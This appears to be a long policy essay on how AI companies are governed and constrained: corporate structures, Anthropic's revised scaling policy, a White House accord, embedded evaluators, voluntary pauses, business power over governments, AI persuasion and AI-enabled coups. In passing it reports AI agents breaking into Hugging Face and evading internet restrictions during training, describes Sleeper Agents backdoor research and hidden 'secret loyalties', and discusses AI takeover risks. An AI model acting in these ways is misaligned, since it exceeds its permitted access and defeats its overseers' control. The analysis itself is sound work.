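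OpenAI cannot easily rewrite these terms alone, since two state attorneys general negotiated them and could take it to court. However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they would largely be supervising themselves. The attorneys general have no staff testing AI models and can only act on dangers they know about. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, which gave investors more to lose from a long delay.

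### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, designed a different check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. In December 2023 it elected one of five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it could replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him.

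Ordinary shareholders have little power over Anthropic. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may make decisions that reduce the value of their shares (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*).

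This protects a safety decision from investors if the founders want to make it. The trust matters most when the founders do not want to, and its independence is less certain in that case. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. Under the design that Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

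In November 2023 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. If the trustees turned the board against Amodei, the other founders and much of the staff could threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's employees did. Nobody will know how strong the trust is until the trustees oppose the founders over something important.

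### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also bind themselves through published safety policies. Anthropic issued the first from a frontier developer in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into levels. Once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

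Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but most of the stricter ones for future models became recommendations to the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

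Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post announcing the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were out before they ended. The strictest security measures might be impossible without help from governments, and the US government had shown little interest in safety rules.

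Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
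| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the most likely kind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei himself says only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

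Many people thought the old promise was firmer than it was. One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But Williams and Freund point out that, from its second version, the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that its promise was binding. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

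Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that an open admission is better than a promise the company would not keep, and that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. The new policy also requires Anthropic to report publicly every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met, almost three months early, a goal for testing its safeguards, based on its own comparison.

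No outsider could enforce the old pledge, and Anthropic could change it alone. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times, reaching version 3.4. Some revisions strengthened outside checks. For example, one in April let the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

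Dropping the pledge also seems to have done the company little commercial harm, since investors valued it at more than $1 trillion nine months later. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge before having to choose between keeping and breaking it.

### What employees can stop

Frontier developers depend on researchers who are hard to replace and whom rivals would gladly hire. Staff objections helped end one OpenAI executive's election donations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers raised safety concerns.

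Employees have also used this power to remove a limit on their company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anyone who owns shares in an AI developer has some reason to want its next model released.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees publicly stated their concern about the speed of AI development, but their signatures do not oblige any company to act. The 2023 letter worked because Microsoft had offered the signatories jobs, which made their threat to leave believable. Employees who want the whole industry to slow down cannot make an equivalent threat, because if they left, another frontier developer would hire them to do much the same work.

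People who resign on principle face the same difficulty. Their departures warn the public, but also leave the company with fewer people inclined to object. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic the same month. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters on the day of its market debut.

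Insiders may be more useful as a source of information. Anthropic shares complete risk reports with most of its staff, lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Only the company enforces those promises, although California's SB 53 now separately protects whistleblowers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his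 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company agreed to four things, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes:

- to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that they do not hack other systems;
- to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
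- to have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, so it creates no duty that a court could enforce, and it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. A company that lied to investors about having an audit could still face a lawsuit under ordinary law, but one that chose a lenient auditor would have kept its commitment.

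Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law. For now, it gives journalists, employees and legislators a list of things to ask each company about, and its effect depends on whether a bad answer would have consequences for the company.

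### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators earlier that September. Until recently, such evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but it is right that a test just before release cannot prevent an accident during training.

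On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest level need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

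Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. This removes the financial motive that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. The evaluators' right to publish also makes it riskier for Anthropic to break a promise, because it can no longer count on keeping the breach secret.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get teams of examiners with decades of experience, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him calling the arrangement a pilot. Bank examiners also have legal powers. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop Anthropic from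 releasing it, and no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

### Pausing while rivals carry on

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent bypassed restrictions on internet access during training, and OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models, promising to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra became public a few days later. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, said on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

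On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

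Companies competing hard therefore accepted delays that no law required. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months, as Amodei argues. But OpenAI's pauses followed accidents that had already embarrassed it, and each company decided for itself how long to wait. Anthropic also kept updating its existing top models in the preceding months, so it still had new products to sell.

The delay may have cost Anthropic less than Amodei's phrase "costly delays" suggests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought a safer company was worth more, or reacted to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed, and one morning's trading is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

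It is also unclear how much of this restraint was voluntary. Less than a week before its announcement, Anthropic had answered the European Commission's questions about its break-ins, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that expects stricter rules has a reason to show that it can manage without them. But in the same essay, Amodei asked for stricter rules, including letting regulators block the training of a dangerous model. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had asked California not to act against developers until after a catastrophe.

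No company has publicly paused for long enough to let a rival overtake it, so we can learn little from these cases about what would happen if safety required such a pause. The cases also leave out any pauses that companies kept secret, and any that staff proposed and executives refused.

Anthropic's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition matters. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Until such a law binds its rivals, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

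## Could governments become too dependent on AI companies to limit them?

Only a government can make every developer observe the waiting period that Amodei wants. But a government that relies on AI companies for economic growth, computing and military software may hesitate to upset them. Political scientists have debated since the 1970s whether such dependence gives business a power that other groups lack.

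### Why officials anticipate what business wants

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, made the best-known case in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He had earlier helped found pluralism, the theory that policy results from bargaining among many competing interest groups. Blokland recounts in *Politics is no Match for Business* that Lindblom came to think business was different from the other groups.

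In a market economy, companies decide where to build, which technology to use and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a company to pollute a river, but it cannot easily order one to expand. If companies stop investing, people lose their jobs and blame the government. Officials who want to stay in office therefore consider how businesses would react to a policy, and may drop it before anyone lobbies against it.

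Companies also spend far more on politics than trade unions do, but Lindblom thought they would have a privileged position even if they spent nothing. According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, he argued that governments can refuse some of their demands but cannot leave business badly dissatisfied if they want the economy to work.

Blokland gives the example of Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, the thinly populated German state around Berlin. Tesla invested about €5 billion and planned to start with 12,000 employees, in a state with about 1.1 million workers. Other German states wanted the factory too. Brandenburg's leaders met Elon Musk in person, and Tesla built the factory on provisional permits. Environmental reviews and local objections still had some effect. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but the factory did not open until March 2022.

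### The banks that could refuse a bailout

In October 2008 the American and British governments wanted all their large banks to take public money in exchange for shares. If only the weakest took it, taxpayers would own shares in the worst banks and everyone would know which ones were in trouble. But healthy banks did not want the government as a shareholder.

*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compares how the US and British governments dealt with banks that resisted bailouts in 2008. On 13 October, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks. When the head of Wells Fargo objected to taking government money, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said they would call the next day to tell him his bank was short of capital. All nine banks took the money, $125 billion in total. In Britain, HSBC refused and threatened to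 sue, and the government gave up on including it.

The difference was how much each bank depended on its home market, not its financial health. HSBC made only about 20 per cent of its profits in Britain, while JP Morgan did about 75 per cent of its business in the United States and Wells Fargo almost all of it. HSBC's market value had fallen by 14 per cent since the start of 2007, JP Morgan's by 13 per cent and Wells Fargo's by 7 per cent, while most large banks had lost nearly half of theirs.

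A government has more leverage over a company that earns a larger share of its profits in that country. For example, two companies each earn $10 billion in profit a year, and a government wants both to accept a measure that would cost each of them $2 billion. If a company refuses, hostile regulators can halve its profits in that country. A company that earns 80 per cent of its profits there would lose $4 billion by refusing, so it accepts. One that earns 20 per cent there would lose only $1 billion, so it refuses.

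By 2014, American taxpayers had made nearly $10 billion on their country's bank bailout, while British taxpayers had lost around $14 billion on theirs, according to *The economic footprint of its banks helped the U.S. to have a better bank bailout than the UK* (Culpepper, 2014). If lobbying had decided the outcome, American taxpayers should have done worse, because American banks had much more contact with their finance ministry than British banks did, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had run Goldman Sachs.

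Culpepper and Reinke also looked at France and Germany. All the major French banks took state money, but only the weakest German banks did. Deutsche Bank, which earned 27 per cent of its income in Germany, publicly refused it.

Culpepper and Reinke's argument depends heavily on the cases of HSBC and Deutsche Bank. After HSBC refused state money, Barclays also avoided it by raising capital in the Gulf, even though Barclays depended heavily on the British market. British officials also said that they had no legal power to force HSBC to take the money. Culpepper and Reinke reply that American banks could have gone to court too, but feared their regulators too much. Woll (2016) studied the same kind of rescue and agrees that lobbying does not explain the differences. But she argues that finance has most structural power when it collectively does nothing and leaves the government to stabilise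 the economy alone, whereas HSBC got its way by acting.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics object that the theory of structural power can explain any outcome, so no case can count against it. Its supporters can say that a government that drops a rule feared losing investment, and that if the government passes the rule, the companies were not so important.

The objection has troubled the theory's defenders because business often loses. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, acknowledges that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile these defeats with the state's supposed dependence on business. After the financial crisis, for instance, Britain made banks hold more capital despite their warnings that this would reduce lending. Vogel (1987), in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*, had already challenged Lindblom's view. Pluralists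 have a simpler explanation. As an article in *The Public Interest* summarises it, how strong business is depends on public opinion, the state of the economy, its own political skill and the strength of its opponents.

Measuring dependence before a dispute makes it possible to test whether dependence predicts the outcome. Culpepper and Reinke came close to this, since anyone could have looked up HSBC's British profits in 2007 and predicted that it would be harder to pressure than Wells Fargo. Their account would have been wrong if Wells Fargo had refused and HSBC had given in.

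Researchers could test Lindblom's theory on AI by comparing states that won a competition for a large data centre with states that came a close second, to see whether legislators in the winning states became less likely to support AI rules. They would also have to check whether the company had lobbied more in the winning states. A difference that remained in places without extra lobbying would support the theory. Finding no difference would count against it, at least for data centres.

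### What governments get from AI companies

Governments depend on AI companies most visibly for investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. That equals more than 2 per cent of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad and not all of it on AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. He cautioned that other industries would have grown faster without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

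A president facing an election might still not want to find out. Share prices add to the pressure, since a rule that frightened investors would reduce many voters' pensions. However, local politicians have less to lose with data centres than with Lindblom's factories, because a data centre that costs more than Tesla's factory may employ only a few hundred people once built.

Governments also rent computing from these companies. In 2022 the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Moving a government's data and software from one cloud provider to another takes years, so a ministry may be reluctant to let a dispute with its provider escalate. But cloud providers and frontier developers are not always the same companies, so a government that depends on Amazon for storage can still be quite free to regulate OpenAI.

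Officials need technical knowledge as well. A regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on what its developer says about it. This is probably the easiest dependence to reduce, because a government can hire technical experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs researchers who run their own experiments on frontier models, including a large study of AI persuasion. It still needs developers' cooperation to get access to models before release.

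Military and intelligence agencies may become the parts of government that depend most on AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are tiny next to the department's budget of close to a trillion dollars a year, but analysts and commanders who have built their work around a particular model could find it hard to do without.

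### What AI companies get from governments

AI companies also need governments. Culpepper complains that scholars of business power tend to study only one side of this kind of mutual dependence, either states that fear losing investment or states that bully foreign banks.

Chips give governments the most leverage. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory that also come from very few suppliers. A government with authority over one of those suppliers can do a lot of damage quickly. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

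A developer also needs electricity, water and planning permission for its data centres, and it needs the courts to protect its models from theft. Local councils can refuse a data centre even when the national government wants one. Meta's request for a nationwide water permit, which the Trump administration agreed to explore, suggests that such decisions matter to the companies.

Governments differ greatly in how much leverage they have over AI companies. Losing access to the American market would devastate a frontier developer, but losing access to a small country would not. A small government that relies on an American model for its tax office therefore has little to offer or threaten in return, and should worry more than a large one when a developer threatens to relocate.

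### The Defense Department against Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested this mutual dependence. Anthropic's model Claude was the first from a frontier developer to run on the classified networks of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

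Anthropic said its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do with data that is legal to buy. The department said it had no plans for either use, but that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. He threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use a law from the Korean War to force it to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries.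 Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

By Culpepper and Reinke's reasoning, Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million when the company's sales were running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much greater threat, because it could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work and scare off other customers. Anthropic told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in sales that year. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate version of the designation while it considered the case.

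The government depended on Anthropic as well. Trump banned the military from using Claude but gave it six months to stop, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the ban.

The American government was willing to hurt a frontier developer whose technology it was using in combat, which suggests that it was not already too dependent on AI companies to act against them. But it did not get Anthropic to change its terms, and the designation did not ruin the company, which investors valued at more than $1 trillion by November. The government could be harsh because OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic. It could not replace the whole industry so easily if every developer refused the same rule.

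The dispute is also weak evidence of whether the government would force safety limits on a developer, because the government was punishing Anthropic for keeping a limit on how officials could use its model. A government that can coerce AI companies may use that ability mainly to get more AI.

### How the option to restrain AI could disappear

The more a government depends on AI companies, the more it loses by limiting them. It might also wait so long that a limit no longer works. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways this could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

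Barnett's plan to stop dangerous AI development would require countries to ban training runs above a certain amount of computation and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade. They would also have to move large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips as factories make them, and let rival countries check that they are complying.

The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to detect than the use of a trained model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Once a dangerous model exists, a government cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

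Barnett then describes how the plan could fail. Smuggling or ordinary sales could spread chips to places where inspectors can't find them. Developers could learn to train one model across many small groups of chips. Better methods could also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the slowest rate would reduce that to about 400 chips in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). At the fastest rate, it would take fewer than 30 chips after two years, so a rule that covers only large data centres would miss it.

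Barnett judges five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, among them better training methods and the public release of a dangerous model. He counts company influence among the four that governments could reverse. A legislature that gives in to a lobby this year can stand up to it next year, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded in the meantime. If he is right, even a temporary win for companies can do permanent damage, and delay matters more in AI than it did with cigarettes.

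His argument has gaps. He defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model as one that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build such a model, or become either after modification, which could cover a very wide range of systems. He also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first to meet his definition. He concludes that governments should prepare early, but someone who thinks the danger unlikely could accept all his facts and still prefer to wait.

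Some of Barnett's remedies would also increase dependence. He wants governments to discourage sales of chips to small buyers and have those buyers rent computing from large data centres instead. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but the companies that own those places would become even more important to the economy.

### When the product can argue for its maker

AI companies may also gain a new way to influence voters, by having their products argue a case to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations.

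In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. An AI model or a human then tried to persuade them in a chat that usually lasted about 14 minutes, and they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, who could earn a £10 bonus. The others, who included professional canvassers and elite debaters, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

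| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers next let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human.

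AI seems to persuade people by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims in an ordinary conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

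The effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and most voters will not spend 14 minutes reading arguments about AI regulation.

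Persuasive AI could help campaigners on any side, including those who want stricter rules, but a developer has the extra advantage of deciding which positions its model's answers support. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so a slight slant repeated across many conversations could matter more than one very persuasive argument. In May 2025, replies from xAI's chatbot Grok began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A developer that wanted to weaken a bill would have to be much subtler, and would risk a scandal that helped its opponents shortly before the vote.

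### Dangerous systems without adequate checks

Weak limits could lead to catastrophe if a developer releases a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has properly tested. Suppose legislators drop independent testing from a bill to avoid losing a data centre. A developer in a close race then tests its next model for two weeks instead of three months, and fails to discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a virus. The developer can shut the model down when it learns of the problem if it only offers the model through its own website, but not if it has published the model's files or someone has stolen them.

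A model might also cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in shows that a leading developer can misjudge what its own systems will do during testing, although the damage was limited and does not show that a later accident would be catastrophic.

This argument holds only if the model can cause enormous harm, the missing test would have found the danger, and other defences fail. If a company used political influence to defeat a badly designed test, nobody would be less safe. Companies also have reasons to avoid disasters, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work voluntarily, though only for weeks or a few months. But the company that takes the risk would not bear most of the damage if it went wrong, so it has less reason to be careful than the public would like.

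### Small groups that no longer need other people

A second danger is that whoever controls advanced AI gains power that nobody can take back. Zingales's circle, in which money buys political power that brings in more money, has usually been limited because even very powerful people need others to work for them. When hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

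Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might take over a country without persuading many people to help. They describe three ways this could become possible:

- a leader deploys AI systems, including military ones, that obey the leader personally instead of the law;
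- someone involved in building a model gives it a secret loyalty, which it keeps when the government or army adopts it;
- a few people get sole access to a model that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Secret loyalties are the hardest to picture, but researchers have trained models with a similar kind of hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that survived years of use in an army would be much harder to build and hide, and no one has shown that it can be done.

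The coup argument also depends on governments handing military force over to AI. An army that keeps humans in charge of its weapons can still refuse an illegal order. Davidson and his co-authors want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and armies to buy AI from several developers so that no single company could compromise all their systems. They also want rules that stop models from helping anyone seize power, including the heads of companies and governments. A developer that blocks outside audits for ordinary commercial reasons would also block the best chance of finding a hidden loyalty.

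In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a coup or other decisive event. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, each company and government department can benefit from employing fewer people, even if nobody wants the combined result.

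Suppose a government now gets $80 of every $100 in tax from workers and $20 from companies. If AI replaces much of the workforce and those figures swap, officials have a stronger reason to keep companies happy and a weaker one to keep citizens educated and healthy. Citizens could still vote, but they could no longer pressure the companies by striking, and the companies could spend part of their larger profits on elections and persuasive AI.

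Lindblom argued that officials had to please business because business employed the voters. Kulveit and his co-authors describe the same dependence, but in a largely automated economy, officials might need the companies more and the voters less.

States that live on oil offer a partial comparison. Some of their governments do not need to tax their citizens and take little notice of them. But Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive this kind of dependence if they exist before the money arrives. The argument also depends on the assumptions that AI will replace most human work and that people will not use their votes to claim a share of the proceeds while they still can.

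### Could governments simply go elsewhere?

Competition among AI developers makes governments less likely to become too dependent on any one of them. The Defense Department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI in a day, at least on paper. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, none can make a government obey by threatening to withdraw. Competition helps much less when a government wants to regulate all the companies, because they may all oppose the same rule. It would also stop helping if one developer pulled far ahead, which could happen if AI systems became good at AI research.

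Governments could also reduce their dependence by using models that anyone can download. A government can run such a model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off or change the terms of use. A country that cannot afford to build a frontier model could become considerably less dependent if it accepts a somewhat weaker one. Small groups would also find it harder to keep powerful AI to themselves. But nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous, so the best remedy for dependence on companies makes Barnett's problem worse.

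Voters' hostility to AI gives politicians a reason to stand up to the companies. In Lindblom's account, officials fear that voters will blame them for lost investment, but when voters are campaigning against a data centre, turning it away can win votes. This hostility may not last. Barnett expects people to grow attached to AI that helps with their work, health or personal lives, though he adds that job losses and misuse could turn opinion against it. If AI first becomes useful and then takes many people's jobs, politicians could face strong demands both to protect it and to restrain it.

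One objection is that a government strong enough to control AI might be more dangerous than the companies. Governments already have armies, police and prisons, and Davidson and his co-authors list heads of state among the people who could use AI to stage a coup. Barnett's plan would let officials decide who may train large models and what research scientists may do. Officials who abused those powers could give one government sole access to the best AI.

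In the Defense Department dispute, Anthropic refused to let the government use its model for mass surveillance, and the government tried to punish it. Many people will be glad that Anthropic could refuse, but it could just as easily have set bad terms, and voters cannot remove its directors. The good intentions of either side give the public little protection. Congress could ban AI surveillance of citizens, which would bind every agency and supplier, and courts could enforce the ban against an administration that broke it. Until Congress does so, the limits on how the American military uses AI depend largely on laws written before these systems existed and on the terms each developer negotiates.

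## When have governments succeeded in limiting powerful industries?

Governments have limited powerful industries, including some that they depended on. The United States broke up its largest oil company and forced banks to give up part of their business. American states made cigarette companies pay towards the cost of treating smokers, and most of the world stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments made banks safer, though the banks have since persuaded them to loosen some of the new rules. All of these industries had resisted limits, often for decades.

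### Why companies do best when few voters are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on corporate takeovers. Organised managers largely got to write those rules. He attributes this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, and much less to campaign donations.

Takeover law matters a great deal to managers, but most voters find it dull. A legislator who masters it wins few votes, so legislators tend to accept what experienced managers tell them. If voters start to care, an ambitious politician can gain by opposing the managers, whose expertise then counts for less. Culpepper concludes that business power falls as an issue becomes more salient, meaning that voters notice it and care about it more.

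*Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of Enron, an energy company whose collapse drew attention to a dull subject. For years, few people had minded that accounting firms sold consulting services to the companies they audited. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts, and Congress restricted such consulting within eight months.

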